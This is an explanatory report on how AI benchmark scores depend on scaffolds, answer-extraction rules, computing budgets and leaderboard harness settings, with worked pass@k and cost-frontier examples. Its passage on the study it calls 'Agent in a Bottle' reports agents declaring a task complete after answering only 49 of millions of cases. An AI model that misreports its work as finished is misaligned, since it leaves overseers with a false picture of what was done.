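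A change to the test reverses the order of two systems only if the lower-scoring one gains on the other by more than the gap between them. LLaMA 65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points on MMLU under HELM. Moving to the LM Evaluation Harness lowered LLaMA's score by 14.9 points and Falcon's by 4.4. This 10.5-point difference exceeded LLaMA's lead, so Falcon came first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all eight models is still 0.90, because most of the gaps were too wide to reverse. A high correlation across many systems is therefore of little use to someone choosing between the best two.

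Rankings are most likely to hold when a change affects all systems similarly, as repairing a broken task usually does. Changing the scaffold or the answer-extraction rule can affect systems differently and reverse their ranking. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 in one scaffold and lost by 36 points in the other. On Financial PhraseBank, EuroLLM-9B trailed the small DeepSeek model by 0.3 points under FLARE's extraction rule and led it by 50 points under the other rule.

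FLARE's loan task rewarded a model for not answering. EuroLLM-9B came first with 66.0%, but 99.5% of its outputs only repeated the two options from the question, and the rule recorded "good" as the answer each time. Hermes-3 gave a real answer for every applicant and scored 34.5%. EuroLLM-9B stayed first under all eight combinations of prompt format and output length that the researchers tried, so a ranking can be stable without being meaningful.

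ImageNot also differs from these cases because Salaudeen and Hardt trained every network on the new data before testing it, so all of them had the same preparation. Language models tested on a benchmark have had different training, and some have been trained more than others on a particular answer format or scaffold.

### Several changes at once

Most of these experiments change one part of the test and leave the rest at a single setting, so their effects cannot simply be added. Suppose a better scaffold raises an agent's score by six points and more memory also raises it by six. If both changes help the agent solve the same tasks, using them together raises the score by only six points. If some tasks need both changes, the gain could exceed twelve.

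Cases like LLaMA 65B are also not a random sample. People investigated that score because it looked wrong, so such cases show how large an effect can be, but not how large it usually is.

A few researchers vary several factors together. Cao and colleagues crossed six models with two prompt formats and, on most tasks, four limits on output length, which produced 204 combinations. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs, rewordings of increasing strength and rising rates of tool failure. The computing required makes this approach difficult for agents. Testing every combination of three scaffolds, three memory limits and three prompts takes 27 versions of the test, or 135 runs at five runs each, whereas changing one factor at a time takes seven versions, or 35 runs.

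## Experiments that change the computing budget

A developer can often raise a system's score without improving the system, by letting it work longer or try again. Researchers have measured this effect by running the same model with different computing budgets. Their results depend partly on what they count toward the budget.

### How cost grows, and what a run actually costs

Asymptotic complexity describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of a problem, ignoring constant factors. A program that compares every pair among *n* records makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so its computation grows roughly with *n*². Measured use is the time or money that one run took on one machine, such as 40 seconds or two dollars.

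A report needs to include the measured amount of computing because constant factors can decide which program uses less. On a problem of size *n*, a program that takes 1,000*n* steps grows more slowly than one that takes *n*² steps, but it takes more steps whenever *n* is below 1,000. Often a report also needs to include how the amount of computing grows with problem size, because a measurement at one size is a poor guide to the amount needed at another.

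Language models show both effects. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the arithmetic for each token as 2 × (*N* + 2*LDC*), where *N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *D* the size of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *C* the number of tokens before it. Adding this up over a text of *T* tokens gives about

2*NT* + 2*LDT*²

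For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and *D* = 4,096, the two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore multiplies the computation by 2.03, but doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 3.2.

An agent's token use can also grow faster than its number of steps. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step and each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps take 55,000 input tokens and twenty steps take 210,000. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, found that raising the message limit from 15 to 30 often more than doubled token use. A budget based on average token use in short tasks can therefore be far too low for long ones.

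### Units of cost

| Unit | Comparable across hardware? | Unaffected by prices? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | No | Yes | Includes network delays, and extra machines can shorten it |
| Processor hours | No | Yes | An hour on a new chip buys more computing than an hour on an old one |
| Arithmetic operations | Mostly | Yes | Ignores memory access and how much work can run in parallel |
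| Calls to a simulator or objective function | Yes | Yes | Ignores the computing between calls |
| Tokens | Yes | Yes | A token takes more computing in a larger model, and models split text differently |
| Attempts | Yes | Yes | One attempt can be far longer than another |
| Energy | No | Yes | Outsiders can rarely measure it in someone else's data centre |
| Money | Indirectly | No | Includes discounts and profit margins |

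Even a count of operations depends on how an operation is defined. The survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that some researchers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation and others count them as two, so their figures can differ by a factor of two. *The Framework Tax* (2023) warns that such counts often fail to predict running time.

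*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that, for the models of the time, the choice of unit can also change which model looks efficient. Many papers then used the number of parameters to measure how much computing a model needs. Two versions of the image model ViT have almost the same number of parameters, 86.6 and 86.5 million. But the version that divides each image into smaller patches needs 78.5 billion operations per image instead of 17.6 billion, and takes 7.17 milliseconds instead of 1.30.

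The Switch Transformer is a language model with many specialised parts, but it uses only a few of them for each token. It looks worse than a standard model with the same number of parameters, but better than one with the same speed or number of operations. Dehghani and colleagues advise researchers to plot quality against every efficiency measure they have, and to limit claims of efficiency to the setup they tested.

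The same problem affects tokens and dollars today. On Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks by token count, but on only one by dollar cost. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn unfamiliar games, found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost less per game, even though its price per token was higher. Kimi K3 used 0.56 million tokens per game, while Sonnet used 0.73 million.

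Wall-clock time depends on how the model reacts to the test machine. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They built faster software for passing actions and screenshots between the agent and the computer, which cut the time spent on this step from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But GPT-6 Astra's total time per task rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0, because screenshots now arrived before menus had opened, so the agent waited and looked again.

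### Training, tuning and use

The cost of a system has three parts:

total cost = training + tuning + (number of uses × cost per use)

Tuning means choosing the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate of a network or the prompt of an agent. Which part of the computing budget is largest depends on how often people use the system. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates by NVIDIA and Amazon that running trained models made up 80–90% of machine learning work, but training may take a much larger share in a recommendation system that needs constant retraining.

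Spending more on tuning can also reduce the cost of each use. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tuned a system that finds the documents needed to answer a question, searching for prompts that were short as well as accurate. Compared with standard tuning, this reduced the cost per use by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the extra tuning cost after about 1,350 tasks. The extra tuning would therefore save money over a million tasks but not over 200, so readers need the tuning cost and the cost per use as separate figures.

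A report that a new method nearly matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute can be misleading. Dehghani and colleagues point out that nobody may have tried to train the old method with less compute. In their example, an image model learned faster on a short training schedule than on a long one but ended up less accurate.

### The best of *n* tuning trials

Researchers usually try many settings and report the best result, so a larger tuning budget gives a method more chances to do well. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best result for each number of trials up to the number run.

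Suppose a researcher picks settings at random, so that the trials are independent. The best of *n* scores is at most *v* only if all *n* scores are at most *v*. If one trial scores at most *v* with probability P(*V* ≤ *v*), all *n* do so with probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. The probability that the best score is exactly *v* is this figure minus the probability that all *n* scores are below *v*. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives

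expected best of *n* = Σ *v* × [P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ]

Dodge and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the trials the researcher has already run, so the curve needs no extra computing.

Suppose method A scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 in five trials, and method B scores 50, 60, 70, 75 and 79. A is better on average, but B has the higher best score. The table gives the expected best score under this formula and under a correction from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

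| Trials | A, original formula | B, original formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 76.9 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 79.0 |

A wins with one trial and B wins with three or more, but the formulas disagree at two. The original formula amounts to drawing *n* results from the list and putting each back before the next draw, so it can draw the same trial twice. With five draws from five trials, it misses the best one 33% of the time. Tang and colleagues proved that this makes the estimate too low on average. Their correction averages the best score over every group of *n* different trials. In simulations based on real text classifiers, the original formula picked the wrong winner when the number of trials was close to the number available. By 20 trials, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals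 for the expected best score contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

The correction does not change the main finding of Dodge and colleagues that the winner can depend on the budget. They compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about ten trials, and the network did above that. They report training times of 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so ten trials of the network take as long as about 250 of logistic regression. The network therefore needs a larger budget to win if the budget is measured in time instead of trials.

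On a related task, they compared three ways of representing words. The one that needed the least computing was best with a budget of less than two hours, and the one that needed the most was best with ten days. A published recommendation to use the third held only for budgets between about six hours and a day.

Their method can also estimate a budget that a paper left out. They needed 55 random trials and 18 days on a graphics processor before they could expect to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. The original developers may have used less computing if they had good intuitions about which settings to try.

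When two systems have different tuning budgets, a comparison may support a conclusion only if the system with the smaller budget wins, because giving that system more tuning would not reverse the result. If the system with the larger budget wins, the method or the budget could be responsible.

### Several attempts at one problem

A user can also spend more each time by asking for several answers. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

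pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the chance of a right answer on each attempt is *p* = 30%, the chance of at least one right answer in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but five attempts use five times as much computing. The user benefits only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the right answer.

Without a checker, people often take the most common answer, and the success rate then depends on how often the wrong answers match. If all wrong answers are the same, as on a yes-or-no question, the right one needs at least three votes out of five. This happens only 16% of the time, so voting is worse than a single attempt. If every wrong answer is different, two votes are enough, and the success rate is 54% with ties broken at random.

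A benchmark average of 30% does not imply a pass@5 of 83% either. If the system always solves 30% of the items and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is still 30%. Testers therefore have to compute pass@*k* for each item and then average. If they make *n* attempts at an item and *c* succeed, the standard estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimate for coding tests because inserting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives results that are too low on average. With a true rate of 30% and ten attempts, the simpler method gives an average pass@5 of 76% instead of 83%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that the estimate assumes independent attempts, so testers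 must not apply it to the separate test cases of one submission.

Brown and colleagues measured how many more problems a model solves when it gets repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But these experiments checked fixes with the benchmark's own tests, which come from the programmers who fixed the bugs. Someone with a new bug usually has no such tests, and would get less from the extra attempts.

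With Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the best result from voting, or from a second model that scored the answers, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a trained method for choosing among 16 answers still closed only 12.5% of the gap between majority voting and pass@16 on a hard set of problems. A report of pass@*k* should therefore state *k* and who or what would choose the answer in practice.

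### A warning from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues used repetition to test whether elaborate agents deserved their reputation. At the time, several agents led the rankings on the coding test HumanEval. They planned, debugged or "reflected" on failed programs. The researchers compared three of them with simple strategies that used the example tests supplied with each problem:

- *Retry:* ask the model again if its program fails, up to five times.
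- *Warming:* do the same but raise the temperature each time, so that the answers vary more.
- *Escalation:* start with a cheap model and move to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. The Reflexion and LDB agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the LATS agent cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced these agents had presented cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to identify progress, because anyone can raise it by paying for more retries. They left open whether planning and reflection would help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

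### The same model at several budgets

Newer studies use much harder tasks and much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model had five runs per task under each of two conditions. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in one condition they learned whether each was correct. When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary.

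The table gives the average gain from the upper end of the usual budget range to the largest budget tested. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
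| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Models may still have much to gain on Terminal-Bench from a larger budget than usual, although the researchers conclude otherwise. They raised the budget by only 37% (last column), and in their own check all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because it is based on 12 problems.

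These scores also count a run as successful if *any* submission was correct, even if the model was never told which one. This is close to pass@*k* and gives higher scores than a user would see in practice. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Repeated submissions alone added between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam).

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total budget. With a perfect checker, ten short runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. Scores can therefore depend on how the tester divides the tokens among runs, which readers can't learn from the total alone.

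The newest models usually gained most from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. A comparison at a small fixed budget can therefore understate how much models have improved.

More tokens do not always help, even when an agent runs out. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly hit its token limit in failed attempts at hacking tasks, but a much larger limit hardly improved its success rate. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to build programs that need little computing and reproduce what a language model can do. When the researchers stopped enforcing the limit, some agents improved substantially, but most remained well below the language model. In the original test, 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete.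 One agent did so after answering 49 cases out of millions, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

Experiments can also change the budget through the reasoning setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it acts. Aggarwal and colleagues varied this setting on 50 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. Moving Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. The time per task fell from 492 to 268 seconds, even though the model wrote more than twice as many tokens, because it stopped repeating actions that did not work and needed 33 steps instead of 56. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same change left the score at 91.6% and doubled the cost. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, the change raised that model's score from 35.3% to 59.9%. Going from medium to high added only 0.2 points and cost 72% more.

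The scaffold affects how much a larger budget improves results. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect facts about fruit-fly genes from the scientific literature, with a limit of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 papers per gene. One scaffold gave each paper to a separate helper and passed on only the findings. It recovered 37% of the known gene functions with one paper and 54% with 16. Another scaffold put every paper into a single long conversation. Its results on gene functions peaked at fewer papers, and it cost more than the first scaffold at every limit.

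Comparing different systems gives weaker evidence about the effect of the computing budget than rerunning one system with different budgets. *BeyondSWE* (2026) reports that success at coding tasks levels off or falls among runs that used many tokens. Hard tasks probably cause both long runs and failures, so this does not show that the extra tokens did harm. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, more expensive agents tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.80), but the agents also used different models.

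### Curves and frontiers

Researchers who develop optimization algorithms have a standard way to report results across budgets. Their programs search for the input that gives the best value of some function, and each evaluation may require a slow simulation. The researchers plot the best value found so far against the number of evaluations. This anytime curve shows how good the program's result would have been if it had stopped at any point.

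The same method works for agents. Suppose a tester gives an agent ten runs at a task, with a limit of 1 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 tokens, and the other seven fail after using the full million. The success rate is 10% at a budget of 200,000, 20% at 400,000 and 30% from 600,000 on. The ten runs used 8.2 million tokens, or 2.7 million per success. With a limit of 600,000, they would have used 5.4 million, or 1.8 million per success. The curve shows the agent's success rate at each budget and when to stop a run.

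McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way from long runs. This shortcut is valid only if the agent would have behaved the same under a smaller limit. An agent that knows its limit may plan its work to fit, so testers who announce the limit should rerun the test at each one, as Zhang and colleagues did.

To compare many systems, testers can plot accuracy against cost. A system is on the cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version that also compares each system with random mixtures of other systems. Suppose A solves 60% of tasks at $1 per task and B solves 80% at $5. Sending each task to A or B with equal probability solves an average of 70% at $3 per task. A third system that solves 65% at $3 is therefore off the stricter frontier, although neither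 A nor B alone beats it on both measures.

The frontier excludes models that cost more without scoring higher, which makes some choices easy. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at very high effort both scored 91.6% in about the same time, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71. In *FLYAOC*, GPT-5-mini recovered 56.5% of the facts on average at $0.40 per gene, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 54.8% at $15.81. When the model that scores higher also costs more, the choice depends on how much the user values the higher score. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra solved 75.0% of tasks and Gemini 59.9%, but Astra cost $7.39 per task and Gemini $2.91.

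Noise in the measurements also makes a frontier uncertain. At low effort, Astra scored 90.8% on OSWorld in 90 seconds, and at very high effort it scored 91.6% in 127 seconds. Both settings are on the time frontier. But scores at low effort had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five repetitions, so the 0.8-point advantage of very high effort may be due to chance. Each point needs an uncertainty interval, and a system measured just off the frontier may belong on it.

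### Prices, secrecy and the highest possible score

One objection to reporting costs is that they go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues accept this objection for scientists who study models, and suggest that these scientists compare computing instead of dollars. But buyers need the current price, and parameter counts can be a misleading substitute for it. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although both use about the same number of parameters per token.

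A report can serve both groups by giving the token counts, the prices and the date, so that anyone can recalculate the bill. The counts have to list new input, stored input and output separately, because providers often charge less for input they have stored from an earlier request. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), the agents read about 2.2 billion input tokens, of which 64% were stored. The bill was $3,114 at full price and $1,394 with the discount.

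Secrecy is harder to overcome, because developers of commercial models may not disclose what they spent on training or tuning, and outsiders cannot reliably work it out from the price. Testers can still record the tokens billed, the time, the number of attempts and the money they paid, as some live leaderboards do. They should list the training cost as unknown. These records can support claims about the cost of using the models, but not claims that one company's training method is more efficient than another's.

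The last objection is that cost does not matter when testing what a system can do at all. A government that wants to know whether a model could help attackers, for example, should not stop the test at $5. McFadyen and colleagues agree that large budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, and add that small budgets show what everyone else could do. But a single score at a large budget is not the model's maximum if its score is still rising with the budget, as it was for all ten models on the hacking exercises.

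A model's highest possible score may not be meaningful without a limit on computing. Brown and colleagues note that, given unlimited attempts, a model with some chance of producing any possible text would produce a correct answer to every problem. Its pass@*k* would approach 100% however weak the model was. A claim about the highest possible score therefore needs to specify a budget, such as the computing available to a particular kind of attacker.

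## Public leaderboards and disputed scores

Most people who compare AI systems read a leaderboard, a table or chart of systems and their benchmark scores, instead of running tests themselves. A few leaderboards also publish the cost of obtaining each score, so readers can see some effects of the computing budget without repeating the experiments.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton University's *HAL* (Holistic Agent Leaderboard) covers nine benchmarks for agents. Each entry lists the scaffold, the model, usually its reasoning setting, the score and the dollar cost of running the benchmark. The harness records every call to the model and tracks the tokens used. The team encrypts these records before publishing them so that scrapers collecting training data do not pick up the test material. For the study that introduced the leaderboard, Princeton University spent about $40,000 on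 21,730 task attempts, or $1.84 per attempt.

Princeton University's *About HAL* explains why the leaderboard includes cost by default. A developer who sees only accuracy cannot tell whether an agent's 1% advantage came at ten times the price. Some of the leading entries show how far cost and accuracy can diverge:

| Benchmark | More expensive entry | Cheaper entry |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o3, 9.2%, $111.11 | o4-mini, 9.2%, $1.74 |
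| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56.0%, $42.11 | o4-mini, 56.0%, $11.36 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | Claude Sonnet 4, 40.0%, $1,577.26 | GPT-5, 42.3%, $171.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software) | Claude Opus 4.1, 68.0%, $1,351.35 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72.0%, $463.90 |

In every pair, the cheaper entry scores at least as well. Both SciCode scores are consistent with six solved problems out of 65, which would mean each solved problem cost about $18.50 with o3 and 29 cents with o4-mini. Only the SWE-bench entries share a scaffold. On SciCode, the o3 entry used a scaffold with tools and the o4-mini entry did not, so the table cannot show whether the model or the scaffold caused the extra cost.

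The leaderboard's front page gives no confidence intervals, and some of the gaps in accuracy are small. The SWE-bench scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 tasks, so Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by only two tasks. Chance could easily explain that lead, but not a threefold difference in cost. The leading entries all use models from 2025, and the team has paused adding new models while it works on reliability.

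### o3 at two budgets

When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI o1 Results* argued that testers could no longer compare two systems by their outputs alone. Accuracy rose with the amount of computing used during the test, and OpenAI had picked one point on that curve without publishing efficiency figures.

That December, the foundation tested OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier set of grid puzzles than ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet announced that o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (reproduced in Willison, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

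The extra computing roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. That is an average gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold rise in computing. The size of the gain is quite uncertain because the test set had 100 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). An unpaired 95% interval for the total gain runs from about 1 to 22 points.

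The budget also affected whether o3 had reached the foundation's target. ARC Prize promised to keep its main contest open until an efficient, open-source system scored 85%. o3 did not meet these conditions, though a reader who saw only its 87.5% score might have thought it did. The run that scored 87.5% used far more computing than the leaderboard allowed, the run within the limit scored below 85%, and o3 was not open source.

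Chollet also said in his announcement that OpenAI had trained the system on the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls this system "o3-preview" to distinguish it from the o3 that OpenAI released later. People who bought access to the released model could not assume that the December scores applied to it.

### Cost on the ARC Prize leaderboards today

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and joins the points for one model at different reasoning settings. If a model fails to finish the test, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as wrong. It also flags costs it has estimated from another model's prices.

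For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the score and cost at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

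With the Provider Adapter, which lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves, each increase in effort lowered the cost, while the scores hardly changed. The famous 99.9% is the best of six results between 96.7% and 99.9%, and its lead over the others may be luck. Repeated runs would help to settle this, but the twelve results together cost about $358,500, so five runs at each setting would cost about $1.8 million.

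According to a note on the leaderboard, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All the Astra runs cost more, but ARC Prize directs readers to the leaderboard for those runs, so the note may apply only to the older benchmarks.

ARC Prize also estimated the cost of human play, which depends heavily on what is counted. It paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. If only the brain's energy use is counted, at electricity prices, a game costs 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less than $12.78. The higher figure includes the person's time and willingness to take part, just as Astra's bill includes whatever profit OpenAI makes on the tokens.

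The foundation's Kaggle contests control cost by setting the same limits for every entrant in advance. ARC Prize has described the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. A common limit makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show how well the same programs would do with more computing.

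A third list, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, accepts self-reported results from developers. Its entries on the public ARC-AGI-3 games include a system that scored 99.0% for $400 and another that scored 38.1% for $18,000. Two of the 14 entries give no cost. ARC Prize does not verify these scores, and entrants could study the public games while building their systems. The list is therefore less useful for judging any particular system than for showing that a high cost does not guarantee a high score.

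### What cost adds to a comparison

Cost is most informative when two systems score about the same. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. By the rough estimate given earlier, this index can distinguish two models only if their scores differ by at least about 3 points, so the cost difference is the more reliable finding. Cost figures should also be dated because prices change. Stored input costs $0.40 per million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $1.00 with GPT-6 Astra, which makes agents that often reread their history cheaper to run.

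Batzner and colleagues used their collection of published results to examine how the scaffold affects an agent's cost. They plotted accuracy against cost for each pairing of model and scaffold, connecting results for the same model. On CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 scored the same in Codex and OpenClaw, but was cheaper and faster in Codex.

On CORE-Bench Hard, the choice between Claude Code and CORE-Agent depends on the model. Claude Code cost less with both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. With Opus 4.5 it was also far more accurate, so it was the better choice. With Opus 4.1 it was 8.9 points less accurate, so a buyer would have to decide whether those points were worth the extra money. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would choose correctly for Opus 4.5 but miss the trade-off for Opus 4.1.

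Few published results allow this kind of analysis. Batzner and colleagues write that cost "remains underreported and difficult to infer". Readers can rarely work it out by testing systems themselves. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding agent benchmarks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and two missing settings

Most published scores attract little scrutiny. Disputes tend to arise when a result looks wrong or when a competitor could gain by challenging it, so they cannot show how often a missing detail changes a public comparison. A dispute can show that this happened in a particular case, but it seldom reveals whether someone left the detail out on purpose.

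A dispute began in 2026 when ARC Prize recorded a score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalously high" compared with other general-purpose models, since GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43%. But OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games.

OpenAI examined the model's attempts and blamed two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester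 scored 48%.

The change in settings explains a rise to 38.3% from 13.3%, but not from 7.8%, because the 7.8% came from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The article says that Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, which suggests that the 30.2% came from the official leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. If so, the 38.3% and the 30.2% came from different harnesses and different sets of games.

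Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. If its score with the new settings fell in the same proportion, it would get about 22% on the official games, less than Opus 5. The proportion might not stay the same, so the published figures did not establish which model was better.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI recommended that testers instead use the settings it uses in its own products. Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. He ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

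### 99.9% against 7.8%

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, and published both sets of results on launch day. Many people still compared results from different harnesses. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web, the news site that published Constantin's article, had printed the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

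Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55. The omission exaggerated the progress between the models but did not reverse their order.

Constantin's title goes too far in the other direction. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, which ARC Prize also called state of the art. The adapter let the model retain more of its own work but gave it no solutions to the games.

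OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI had already argued in July that testers should use these settings, so its choice of figure is weak evidence that it meant to mislead. Constantin adds that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence.

The two harnesses can also produce different winners. In the December 2026 results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter, which is higher than Claude's standard score, but only 49.8% without one. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both truthfully advertise a top score on ARC-AGI-3, and a buyer would need to know which harness produced each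 score.

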